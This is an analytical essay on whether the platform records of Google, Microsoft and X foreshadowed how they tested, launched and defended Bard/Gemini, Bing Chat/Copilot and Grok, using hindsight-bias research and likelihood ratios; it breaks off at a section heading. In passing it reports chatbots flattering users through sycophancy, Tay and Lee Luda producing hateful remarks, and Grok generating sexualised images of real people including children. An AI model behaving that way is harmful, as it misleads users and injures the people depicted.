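# Whether the platform histories of Google, Microsoft and X foreshadowed their generative AI conduct

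## The three companies, their platforms and the claim

Google, Microsoft and X ran consumer services for years before they offered the public a generative chatbot, a program that writes its own replies to whatever a user types. Google had the video site YouTube. Microsoft had Windows, which runs on most of the world's personal computers, and for one day in 2016 it also had a chatbot named Tay. X had the social network called Twitter until July 2023. Between February and November 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, Google released Bard, and xAI, the sister company of X, released Grok. Critics of the older services soon complained that the companies were repeating their past conduct.

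The claim has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, platform conduct predicted AI conduct. An observer who knew only a firm's platform record, meaning how it ran its consumer services before its first generative chatbot reached the public, could have forecast how the firm would test, release, document, correct and defend its AI products. That forecast would also have been better than one made by someone who knew only that the firm was a large technology company. This second condition matters because, if every large firm rushed out its chatbot, an observer could have predicted that Google would do so without knowing anything about YouTube.

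In its weak form, the claim is that the record gave enough warning of certain kinds of trouble to justify a closer look, but did not show what would go wrong or how badly. This is much easier to defend, perhaps too easy, because a firm with twenty years of history nearly always has something in its past that resembles a later failure.

Most writers who make the comparison are describing the industry as a whole. Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argued in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that chatbot makers, like social media companies before them, run their own safety research and ask the public to trust it. Even under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the main laws on testing AI, the company largely picks the method and decides what counts as harmful behaviour. Evins (2025), who spent a decade in government affairs at Twitter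 and Meta, wrote in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that the old habits of building fast, launching early and scaling aggressively had returned.

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier came closer to naming specific companies. They had made the general argument in March 2024, in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. Their *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) then listed Google and Microsoft among the firms with "every incentive to follow the same path as the social platforms". But the list also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no social platform, so the argument rests on incentives rather than history. The Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, makes something like the strong form of the claim. It holds that many of the same companies, including Meta and Google,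 have brought one playbook from social media to AI: deploy quickly, promise to fix things later and treat safety as public relations.

Politicians and commentators were already raising such concerns in the first half of 2023. In February, when Bing Chat was two weeks old and Grok did not exist, a columnist at Fortune (2023) dated a new era of "Big Tech recklessness" from Elon Musk's handling of Twitter. A published warning about X therefore came before its chatbot, though it concerned recklessness in general and did not forecast how a chatbot would behave. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) described a US Senate hearing on AI that May at which members of both parties agreed that Congress must not repeat its mistakes with social media.

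Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI complicates the strong form of the claim. Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and published a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The Decoder reported her argument that Facebook began with strong promises on data protection and weakened them under pressure from its advertising business. If she is right about OpenAI, a firm can repeat social media's mistakes without having made them before, and the business model predicts the conduct whether or not the firm has a platform history.

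The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, rejects the analogy. He distinguishes communication technologies that make people's sense of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from those that make it converge, such as American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. He groups chatbots with television because a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until the user gives it some context, whereas a social media feed is different for each user. The philosopher Dan Williams had made a similar point in a passage that Roper (2026) reproduced in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calling language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts.

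John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times took up this idea in March 2026, using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quoted his column and contrasted it with a psychiatrist's article on "AI psychosis", delusions that some people develop in long exchanges with chatbots. A week later, a writer at UnHerd (2026) called Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable". Matthews himself is least sure about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, because it can make one person's chatbot very different from everyone else's.

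Even if Matthews is right about how chatbots affect public opinion, a company could release a technology that brings people's views together and still release it carelessly. He says outright that his argument gives no reason to discount other harms, such as nonconsensual pornography and cyberattacks. His argument weakens the case for expecting AI to cause the same harms as social media, but it has little bearing on whether to expect the same conduct from the companies.

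### Three pairs of products

YouTube opened in 2005 as a place where anyone could post a video, and Google bought it the next year. The relevant complaint is about the videos that YouTube's software recommended. Google responded to ChatGPT with Bard, which it renamed Gemini in 2024 after its underlying family of models. AI Overviews is a separate product that puts a model-written summary above the ordinary links on Google's search page.

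Microsoft fits the social media comparison least well. Windows is an operating system without a central feed, and the standing criticism of it concerns security. Tay is also an odd fit because it was itself a chatbot, but it belongs with the older record because Microsoft ran it on Twitter and other messaging services seven years before Bing Chat. It is the closest precedent that any of the three firms has. Bing Chat, codenamed "Sydney" internally, put a conversational model inside Microsoft's search engine, and the company later folded it into a range of assistants called Copilot. Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes snapshots of the user's screen so that the user can search them later. The questions for Microsoft are therefore whether one chatbot foreshadowed another, and whether security habits in an operating system carried over to an AI feature in the same system.

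Twitter began in 2006 as a network for short public messages. Grok, which xAI released in November 2023, operates partly within that network. Users tag it under a post, often to settle an argument, and it replies in public. Of the three AI products, it is by far the most closely integrated with the platform that preceded it.

| Firm | Platform side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube: launch in 2005, purchase by Google in 2006 | Bard: 21 March 2023. Gemini as the chatbot's new name: 8 February 2024. AI Overviews in US search: 14 May 2024 |
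| Microsoft | Windows: first version in 1985. Tay: 23 March 2016, offline within a day | Bing Chat: 7 February 2023. Copilot as the chatbot's new name: November 2023. Recall: announcement on 20 May 2024, general release in April 2025 |
| X | Twitter: launch in 2006, sale to Elon Musk on 27 October 2022, new name X in July 2023 | Grok: November 2023 |

Each company's platform record ends with the launch of its first chatbot, in February 2023 for Microsoft, March 2023 for Google and November 2023 for X. X's record covers about sixteen years under earlier management and one year under Musk.

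### Who owned what, and when

Of the three companies, Google has had the most stable ownership of its platform and its AI work. In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. YouTube stayed inside Google, while DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, became a sister company. In April 2023, a month after Bard opened, Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. YouTube and the AI laboratories have therefore had the same parent throughout, but the people who ran YouTube's recommendations and the people who train Gemini work in different parts of the company. Whether to compare the company or the division is discussed in the next section.

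Microsoft owned Tay and Windows outright, but the model behind Bing Chat came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in 2019 and billions more in January 2023. Microsoft connected the model to its search engine, set the launch date and supplied the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, normally unseen by users. When Bing Chat misbehaved, OpenAI's training and Microsoft's decisions may both have been causes, and an outsider could not easily tell how much each contributed.

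Microsoft now has its own line of models, called MAI for Microsoft AI. It released seven of them at once in November 2026. In the announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI said that one of them, MAI Code 2, had 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. Microsoft is now competing with the supplier whose models its assistant first used. Because Microsoft trains the MAI models itself, the behavior of products that run on them is a little easier to attribute to the company.

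X has changed owners three times since 2022. Musk bought Twitter, then a public company, in October 2022 for about 44 billion dollars, and founded xAI separately in 2023. In March 2025 xAI acquired X in a share exchange, which put the social network and the Grok chatbot in one company for the first time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed that company in February 2026. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and Grok now runs under the new name (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*). The ownership changes also have legal consequences. Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images in November 2026, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

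Elon Musk controlled both X and its chatbot, Grok, throughout these transactions. Google and Microsoft had no equivalent figure, as their founders had stepped back from daily management well before 2023.

### Ranking what others made, and making it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user. On a service like YouTube or Twitter it works in roughly two steps. It pulls some hundreds of candidates, or a thousand or more, out of an enormous stock of videos or posts. Then a model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to watch, like, reply or complain, and combines the estimates into a score:

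$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(k \mid u, i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, $k$ runs over the possible reactions and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to each reaction. The items with the highest scores go to the top. In the ranking code that Twitter published in the spring of 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report for abuse minus 369. People outside the company make nearly all the items in the pool, and the company chooses the weights and decides which items to bar.

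A generative model produces the content itself. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, and often images, until it can predict the next fragment from the ones before it, and then train it further on judgements of its answers. When a user asks a question, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Nobody uploaded that answer, and quite possibly nobody had written it before. According to the German broadcaster DW, AI "is not a feed we scroll through" but a system that answers people and increasingly acts for them.

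Platforms and chatbots need different safety work. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, rules and tools that a service uses to limit abuse and illegal content. On a platform, those staff mostly review content that already exists and remove or demote the bad items. A chatbot's answers do not exist in advance, so the developer has to shape the model's behaviour beforehand through training, the system prompt and filters on inputs and outputs, and then test whether this worked. The developer reports the results in a model card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, testing and known risks. Feeds have never had a comparable standard document.

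The main reason to doubt that a company's platform history predicts its generative AI conduct is that a firm could be good at moderating content and bad at training models, or the reverse. YouTube's trouble with extreme videos is good evidence of how well Google finds and demotes other people's material, but rather poor evidence of how well it can train a model not to invent facts.

The law also differs. Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but a company that writes the text itself may not have that protection. Sanders and Schneier point to a case in which Air Canada had to honour a promise made by its customer-service chatbot. Without the protection, a firm that had been careless might become more careful. Matthews suspects that the prospect of very large payouts is already pushing companies to train sycophancy out of their models.

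The evidence is also uneven. Belli points out that researchers can study a feed from outside, at least for public profiles, by collecting what it shows. Only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot, so an outside auditor has to ask users to donate their chats. Grok is a partial exception, since many of its replies appear publicly on X. Any count of known failures will therefore tend to make Grok look worse beside Gemini and Copilot than it would if all three chatbots' replies were equally public, though it is hard to say how much worse.

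Belli's other contrast suggests instead that a company's platform record could understate the risk from its chatbot. Platforms infer what people want from what they click, whereas chatbot users state it, sometimes along with medical details or secrets they have told nobody else. A company with a middling record on inferred data now holds considerably more sensitive information.

Conduct that depends on people rather than on the type of software should carry over best, such as when managers decide to launch, how many testers they pay for, what they tell a regulator and how quickly they admit a fault. The writer at DW bases the analogy on this, arguing that a technology's largest effects come from its incentives. Yet even in these areas, a bad record can be a sign of either worse or better conduct later. A writer at Tech Policy Press argued that scandals over elections, mental health and genocide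 forced the platforms to take safety more seriously. If so, the firm with the worst past might also have the most experienced staff, provided it kept them.

Some products combine ranking with generation. In Google's AI Overviews, ranking software helps choose the web pages and a generative model then writes the summary, so a ranking fault can affect what the summary says. If YouTube's record helps predict the behavior of any of Google's AI products, it is more likely to do so for AI Overviews than for the Gemini chatbot when it answers from its training alone.

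## Choosing what to compare: company, division, leader or product

Critics who say that "Google" or "Musk" has done this before are referring to different kinds of past, a company's and a leader's. For these firms, the unit of analysis, meaning whatever is tracked from past to present, could be a company, a division, a leader or a product line. Each choice depends on a belief about what carries over from the old service to the new one.

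Comparing companies assumes that incentives carry over, because the same revenue pays for both products, the same board approves the budgets, and the same lawyers advise on what to admit. Comparing divisions assumes that staff and review procedures carry over, so the people who approved the last launch will approve the next one with much the same checklist. Comparing leaders relies on one person's priorities and tolerance of risk, which can follow that person from firm to firm. A new product also inherits technology and users from earlier products in its line, including any users who have already learned how to break them.

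The overlaps between the older records and the later chatbots are patchy:

| Older record and later product | Company | Division | Leader | Product line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and Bing Chat | Same | Bing worked on both | Satya Nadella ran Microsoft in 2016 and 2023 | Both chatbots, with different technology |
| YouTube and Gemini | Same parent | Different | Sundar Pichai above both, with different heads below him | Different |
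| Twitter before October 2022 and Grok | Different owner and board | Most senior staff gone | Different | Same network, new technology |
| Twitter under Musk and Grok | Separate firms until March 2025 | Different | Same | Same network, new technology |
| Character.AI and Gemini | Separate firms | Founders joined Google in 2024 | Different at the top | Both chatbots |

### Four cases that strain the units

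Tay and Bing Chat look like the easiest pair to compare. They came from the same company under the same chief executive, but they used different technology. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released Tay together, and describes such bots as research projects that might never become products. Microsoft built Tay from public data and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Bing Chat was a flagship product, and it combined OpenAI's model with a set of Microsoft techniques called Prometheus, according to Microsoft's launch announcement.

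The product line also includes a closer technical precedent for Sydney than Tay. Semafor reported that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India, on earlier models, since late 2020, and that "Sydney" was a code name several years old.

Microsoft's other early chatbot, XiaoIce, fared much better than Tay with a different audience. The company released it in China in 2014, and by Vanian's account it was talking to 15 million people on the social network Weibo by the time Tay launched. An essay from Santa Clara University recalled that some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two bots. If similar software did well with one public and disastrously with another, Tay failed partly because of where Microsoft released it. Its failure is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how a different model would behave inside a search engine.

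Comparing divisions gives a more hopeful forecast, because Microsoft created its main review procedures after Tay. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it had set up a team to attack its own AI systems in 2018 and, with OpenAI, had established the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. The company said the board had reviewed GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat. The New Yorker later reported, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. Both accounts of the board can be true, because it may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test. But if the report is right, a division's written procedures are weak evidence of its conduct until someone checks whether managers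 followed them.

Google poses the opposite problem, because YouTube and DeepMind share a parent company but almost nothing below it. Susan Wojcicki ran YouTube from 2014 to early 2023, while Demis Hassabis has led DeepMind since its founding. The critics' case depends on YouTube influencing Google's AI work, but the technology that passed between them mostly went the other way, with YouTube's recommendation software using tools from Google Brain. Any influence of YouTube's past on Gemini therefore has to come from the parent company, through advertising revenue, pressure from the top or legal advice.

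AI Overviews is part of Google's search business, so Search is the division to compare it with. Its closest predecessor is the featured snippet, a box that takes an answer from a web page and puts it above the links. In 2017, one displayed a false claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup. Featured snippets would have been more useful than YouTube for predicting bad AI Overviews.

On the night he took over Twitter in October 2022, Musk dismissed the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of legal and policy. He then dissolved the board, and about half the staff lost their jobs within weeks. By the end of the year, Twitter still had its name, its network and most of its users, but the board, the senior lawyers and much of the old safety staff had gone. Using "X" for all seventeen years therefore makes the company look more continuous than it was.

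Character.AI, a start-up that lets users talk to invented characters, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as part of a company. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot at Google and left in 2021, reportedly because Google would not release it. Google rehired them in 2024 and licensed the start-up's technology. Families who sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers also sued Google, which answered that the two were separate companies. A comparison of companies would make Google look cautious in 2021, because it held the chatbot back, but a comparison that followed the founders would also include the similar product they released at their start-up and their return to Google.

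### Regulators have to choose as well

In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation after reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), names that company as the target "with respect to its service X", rather than the maker of Grok.

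Ofcom (2026) explained why in a statement on 3 February. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the bot, it does not search several websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, much of its output may not be. An image that it makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with one another through the chatbot. If the image is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

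Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering a separate case against xAI over age checks. Oddly, if the same model made the same picture for the same person, Ofcom's power to investigate would depend on whether that person had used X or the separate app. According to a post from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, it takes "more than a superficial understanding" of the Act to see why Ofcom pursued one firm and left out the other.

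Other regulators chose a different scope. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation on the same day as Ofcom's statement. It covers X and xAI, and both the development and deployment of Grok, because it concerns how the firms handled personal data. In the EU the dispute is over what counts as part of X. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and X's risk reports leave Grok out. Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok belonged in the reports because company law and its technical links to X make it either part of X's service or a related system.

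Each regulator started from the conduct its law covers, whether the spread of content between users, the use of personal data or the risks of a large platform, and this determined which firms it could examine. The scope of Britain's Online Safety Act turned out to be badly drawn, and the government moved to widen it for future cases. In February, DW reported, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make every chatbot provider meet the Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April, gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services". According to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the new power only lays the groundwork. That October, a House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), still described a law about user-to-user and search services.

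### One question, three pasts

To test whether the past foreshadowed Grok's conduct, we can keep the outcome fixed by using one episode. Vergnolle recounts that in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short prompt, and that the results included sexualised images of children. A forecaster may use only what was known when Grok launched in November 2023.

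Twitter's record from 2006 to October 2022 mostly did not foreshadow what happened with Grok. The company allowed adult content and was slow to deal with abuse, as its chief executive admitted to staff in 2015. It also banned intimate images posted without consent that year, and pornographic deepfakes in 2018. The most telling episode came in 2022, when the company considered selling subscriptions to adult material. The Verge reported that it shelved the project after an internal team tested the plan and concluded that Twitter could not reliably detect child sexual exploitation. From this record, a forecaster would have expected the company to be bad at finding illegal images, but also to know this and to be open to cancelling a launch because of it, which made the decision to release Grok unexpected.

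Twitter under Musk offers a record of only a year. He cut the safety staff and let many banned accounts return. In November 2022 the company began selling verification badges to anyone who paid, then suspended sales within days as impostors bought them. A forecaster would have predicted quick launches with little review, followed by a rollback (withdrawing or narrowing a product after release) once the trouble became public. This time the forecast would have been right, at least about the manner of release. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. But some of that short record points the other way. Musk publicly called removing child exploitation material his first priority, so a forecaster who believed him would have expected particular care there.

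Looking at Musk's other companies gives a third answer. Tesla sold driver-assistance software to the public while calling it a beta, and in February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars over faults in that software. SpaceX deliberately flew Starship prototypes that were likely to explode. Yet its Falcon 9 is among the most reliable rockets ever built and carries astronauts for NASA, which reviews the rocket before putting a crew on it. In March 2023 Musk also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His companies seem to release early and fix problems in public unless someone outside has the power to stop them. No outside body had to approve Grok's image tools before release, so this record would also have predicted a hasty launch, but not the sexual images, which have no real counterpart at a car maker or a rocket company.

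The answer changes with the comparison chosen, from "mostly no" to "yes, on thin evidence" to "yes, if nobody outside can refuse", although Grok's conduct is the same in each case. Someone working backwards from the scandal would naturally choose Twitter under Musk, while a defender of the firm would prefer the earlier Twitter or Falcon 9. A writer could also cheat by combining the poor detection of abuse from before 2022 with the hurried launches that came after, and calling the result X's history.

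This freedom to choose makes a match cheap. Suppose that each of the four units has, by luck alone, a 30% chance of containing something that resembles a later failure. If the four chances were independent, the probability of at least one resemblance would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76.$$

The real figure would probably be lower because the records overlap. Tay, for example, counts in Microsoft's history both as a company and as a maker of chatbots. But a critic can choose which years and incidents to count, which raises the figure again. When a precedent is this likely to be found, finding one is almost no evidence that a platform's history foreshadowed its AI conduct.

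### Fixing the unit by its mechanism

An analyst should choose the unit of comparison before looking at outcomes, based on what is supposed to have carried the old conduct into the new product. If the claim is that advertising revenue makes Google careless, the unit is the company, and the test has to cover all its AI products, including those that caused no trouble. If the claim is that weak reviewers let bad launches through, the unit is the division, and the analyst has to check that the reviewers and their procedures were still in place. If the claim is about software or users, the unit is the product line.

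For X, most critics seem to have Musk's tolerance of risk in mind. That makes the leader the unit of comparison, so their record starts in October 2022 for the network and extends to Tesla and SpaceX, including Falcon 9. They cannot also cite Twitter's failures of 2015 as evidence about him. The earlier years are still useful as a comparison because they show the same network under other leaders. If the trouble came from the network and its users, similar conduct should appear before Musk arrived. If it came from Musk, the launches should change after October 2022. Two decisions from that year suggest that they did, since Twitter shelved adult subscriptions before he took over and rushed out badge sales afterward.

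## Writing down what each platform record predicts

Fixing the unit of comparison limits which history a critic may cite. But a critic who knows the outcome can still overestimate how clearly that history pointed to it, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes experiments in which students read short accounts of obscure events and judged what was likely to follow. One account, of Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the chance of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different ending added as fact, so three of them were given a false ending.

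Students who were told no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, and those told the British had won put it at 57%. Students told the Gurkas had won also gave that ending a higher probability, 38% against 21%, and the estimates for both stalemates rose in the same way. The four groups' estimates for the endings they were told add up to about 171%. Fischhoff ran six such tests on four passages, and in all 24 comparisons students gave a higher probability to the ending they were told, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

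The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had, and 4.28 among those who knew of no ending. People can find a precedent for any outcome in the same way. If Bing Chat had behaved impeccably, writers would probably have cited Tay as the sharp reverse that taught Microsoft caution.

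Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know it, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher on average than uninformed students had. Another 94 guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending overshot by 8.7 points. A critic who writes that anyone could have seen Grok's troubles coming is making much the same kind of guess about what people expected before the outcome was known.

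These experiments are famous, but it is unclear how far to trust them. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat them. One succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias is probably real and moderate in size. Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about it has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

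### Two cut-off dates

The twelve predictions below are reconstructions of what someone might have predicted in 2023. They were made with full knowledge of what the chatbots went on to do, and no procedure can fully remove that knowledge. A forecaster can, however, exclude all evidence from after a fixed date and state each prediction so that it could prove false.

The evidence for Google and Microsoft stops at the end of January 2023. Google's platform record runs until Bard opened in March, but by then Bing Chat had already misbehaved in public, and a forecaster who had seen that would no longer be predicting only from YouTube's history. The evidence for X stops at the end of October 2023, just before Grok launched. X's forecaster therefore has nine more months of evidence and two rival chatbots to draw on, so some predictions about X should be more accurate for reasons unrelated to Twitter.

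### Why a record might carry over, and why it might not

One reason to expect old conduct to last is organizational imprinting, the idea that habits formed early in an organization's life can outlive the people who formed them. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (2025) follows the German optical firm Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Its founder and his business partner insisted on high precision and on designing microscopes from scientific principles, and they passed these habits on through early decisions, teaching, personal example and written rules. The West German half of the firm rebuilt them after 1945, although Zeiss had lost its technical drawings and many of its staff. But Zeiss is an extreme case, picked because its habits lasted, so it can't show how often habits last in other firms.

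De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, found that the original imprint persisted in a venture that had passed to new leaders, but its function and outward form changed over time. Such habits are hard to use in a forecast because they may be recognisable only afterwards. It is also hard to say whose imprint X should bear. If a change of control can imprint a firm as strongly as its founding does, the habits to watch at X began with Musk's takeover and are barely a year old.

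Unchanged incentives and leaders are simpler reasons why a company's AI conduct might resemble its platform record. Google still earned most of its revenue from advertising in 2023, and the same chief executives ran Google and Microsoft before and after their chatbots appeared. In *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, Miller (2024) tested whether misconduct of one kind goes with trouble of another, which is close to what critics say about platforms and AI. Miller followed 6,297 American companies to see whether penalties for things like safety or pollution offences came before restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. About 22% of the yearly observations had a restatement later in the period. The chance was about 7 percentage points higher after a penalty, and Miller suggested that a shared culture, shared internal controls or shared pressure to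 inflate profits might explain the link.

So one kind of misconduct seems to carry over somewhat into others. Yet most penalised firms did not later restate their accounts, and the 7 points come from a model that adjusts for factors including the year and each firm's age, profits and debt. The raw correlation was only 0.013, so knowing a firm's penalties alone would have helped very little in predicting whether it restated its accounts.

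Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that followed corporate offending over at least five years. Several found that past violations predict later ones and that a few firms commit a large share of all violations. Among 567 Dutch companies that handle hazardous substances, 11% committed a third of the violations. But regulators return to companies where they have found faults and so find more, which makes offending look more persistent than it is. Journalists presumably also return to Grok because they have found faults in it before, and so find more.

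The review also gives reasons why a firm's past conduct may become less predictive over time. One study found that past workplace-safety violations predicted new ones when it compared firms with each other, but that the same firms had fewer violations in later years, perhaps because they had learned from being caught. Another linked a change of chief executive to a lower risk of offending. Some studies found that new laws or penalties reduced repeat offences, while others found little effect. For the three AI firms, the changes that might have had such an effect are Microsoft's review procedures after Tay, the near-total change of senior staff at Twitter, and the DSA, whose duties began to bind the largest platforms in August 2023. New staff don't necessarily improve conduct, though, and those at Twitter had cut the safety teams.

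Kluin and colleagues also separate firms that repeatedly break one kind of rule (specialists) from firms that break many kinds (generalists). A specialist probably lacks a particular expertise, whereas a generalist is more likely to have a problem of culture or structure. The claim about AI depends on the three firms being generalists, because building a chatbot takes different skills from running a feed. Most of the 33 studies covered only one or two kinds of offence, so the literature provides little evidence on this point.

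### Twelve predictions

For Google:

1. Google releases AI products under competitive pressure, then narrows them after an outcry. The model is Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched in 2010 and altered within days when users found that it exposed their contacts.
2. Google relaxes its content rules when political pressure shifts.

For Microsoft:

3. Microsoft again puts a poorly tested chatbot in front of the public, as it did with Tay.
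4. Or Microsoft has learned from Tay: it tests properly before launch and contains any trouble within days.
5. Microsoft fixes security faults in its AI products only after outsiders expose them, an old complaint about Windows.

For X and xAI:

6. Grok has few safety staff and few safeguards, like Twitter after Musk's layoffs.
7. The company blames users and critics for harm. In the summer of 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had published research critical of it.
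8. The company restricts outside scrutiny, as Twitter did in early 2023 when it ended free access to its data.

For all three:

9. Protections for children follow launch instead of preceding it. YouTube opened its children's app ten years after the main site.
10. The firms keep their order on disclosure, so that whichever was most open about its platform is most open about its models.
11. The firms keep their order on compliance with regulators.
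12. Rules on political content follow the owner of the day at X, and the government of the day at Google and Microsoft.

Some of these predictions are weaker than they look. The prediction that Google will relax its rules is the most likely to depend on hindsight, because YouTube had mostly tightened its rules under pressure before February 2023. A forecaster at that date would have had to guess that pressure could also lead Google to loosen them. This prediction also overlaps with the final one, so a careless scorer could count a single Google decision twice.

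The third and fourth predictions, that Microsoft repeats Tay or has learned from it, cover most of what Microsoft could have done. One of them was nearly certain to come true, so together they count as at most one successful prediction. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, so a quick withdrawal would fit both predictions. The difference between them is in what Microsoft did before launch.

The two predictions about order can succeed by luck. Three firms can be ranked in six ways, so a random guess would match any one ranking one time in six. A scorer also has to rank the platforms before reading any model cards, or the AI ranking will influence the platform ranking.

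### What a correct prediction is worth

A prediction based on a company's record can come true and still be poor evidence that the record was a useful guide. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in 2022 that 10% to 20% of the American government's corporate criminal resolutions involved repeat offenders, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism*. Without knowing how many law-abiding companies of similar size also have a record, we can't tell whether that figure is high or low, or how well a record predicts crime.

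The missing quantity is the base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable firms, whatever their history. Launches that go wrong are not confined to companies with social networks. In January 2021 Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda after about three weeks because of its hateful remarks. The likelihood ratio puts the comparison into one number:

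$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{the record carries over})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{the record has no bearing})}$$

Multiplying the odds of the starting belief by the ratio gives the updated odds, which can be converted back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Evidence is diagnostic if it is much more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, so its ratio is well above 1.

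These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 80% of firms with a bad record have a failed launch, as do 70% of firms without one. If a firm's record has no bearing on its conduct, it should fail at the 70% rate. The likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the record matters, which is odds of 1 to 1, would be about 53% confident after seeing a failed launch. Now suppose a rarer event happens to 30% of firms with a bad record and 5% of those without one. The ratio is 6, and seeing the event would move the same observer from 50% to about 86%.

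It takes many common failures to close that gap. Even if each were independent of the rest, thirteen events of the first kind would move the observer less than one event of the second kind. Failures at one firm are rarely independent, because one hurried launch can produce several headlines. The observer learns more when a common failure doesn't happen than when it does. If the launch in the first example had gone well, the ratio would have been 2/3, and the observer's belief would have dropped from 50% to 40%.

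By this measure, the predictions that Google rushes products out and then pulls them back, that Microsoft waits for outsiders to find its security faults, and that child protections come late are probably not very informative, since most software companies do these things at some time. Fewer companies sue researchers or cut off their data, so the predictions about how X handles blame and scrutiny could be more diagnostic.

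Hindsight can also distort the ratio. Fischhoff calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds. Suppose a failed launch has a 30% chance whether or not the record matters, so the true ratio is 1. A critic who has just watched this firm fail might double the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, raising its chance of failure to 46%, but leave the figure for other firms at 30%. The ratio becomes about 1.5, and a belief of 50% rises to about 61% without any evidence. Counting how often other firms' launches failed establishes the lower figure, but someone still has to judge the upper one after the event.

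## Google: from YouTube's recommendations to Gemini and AI Overviews

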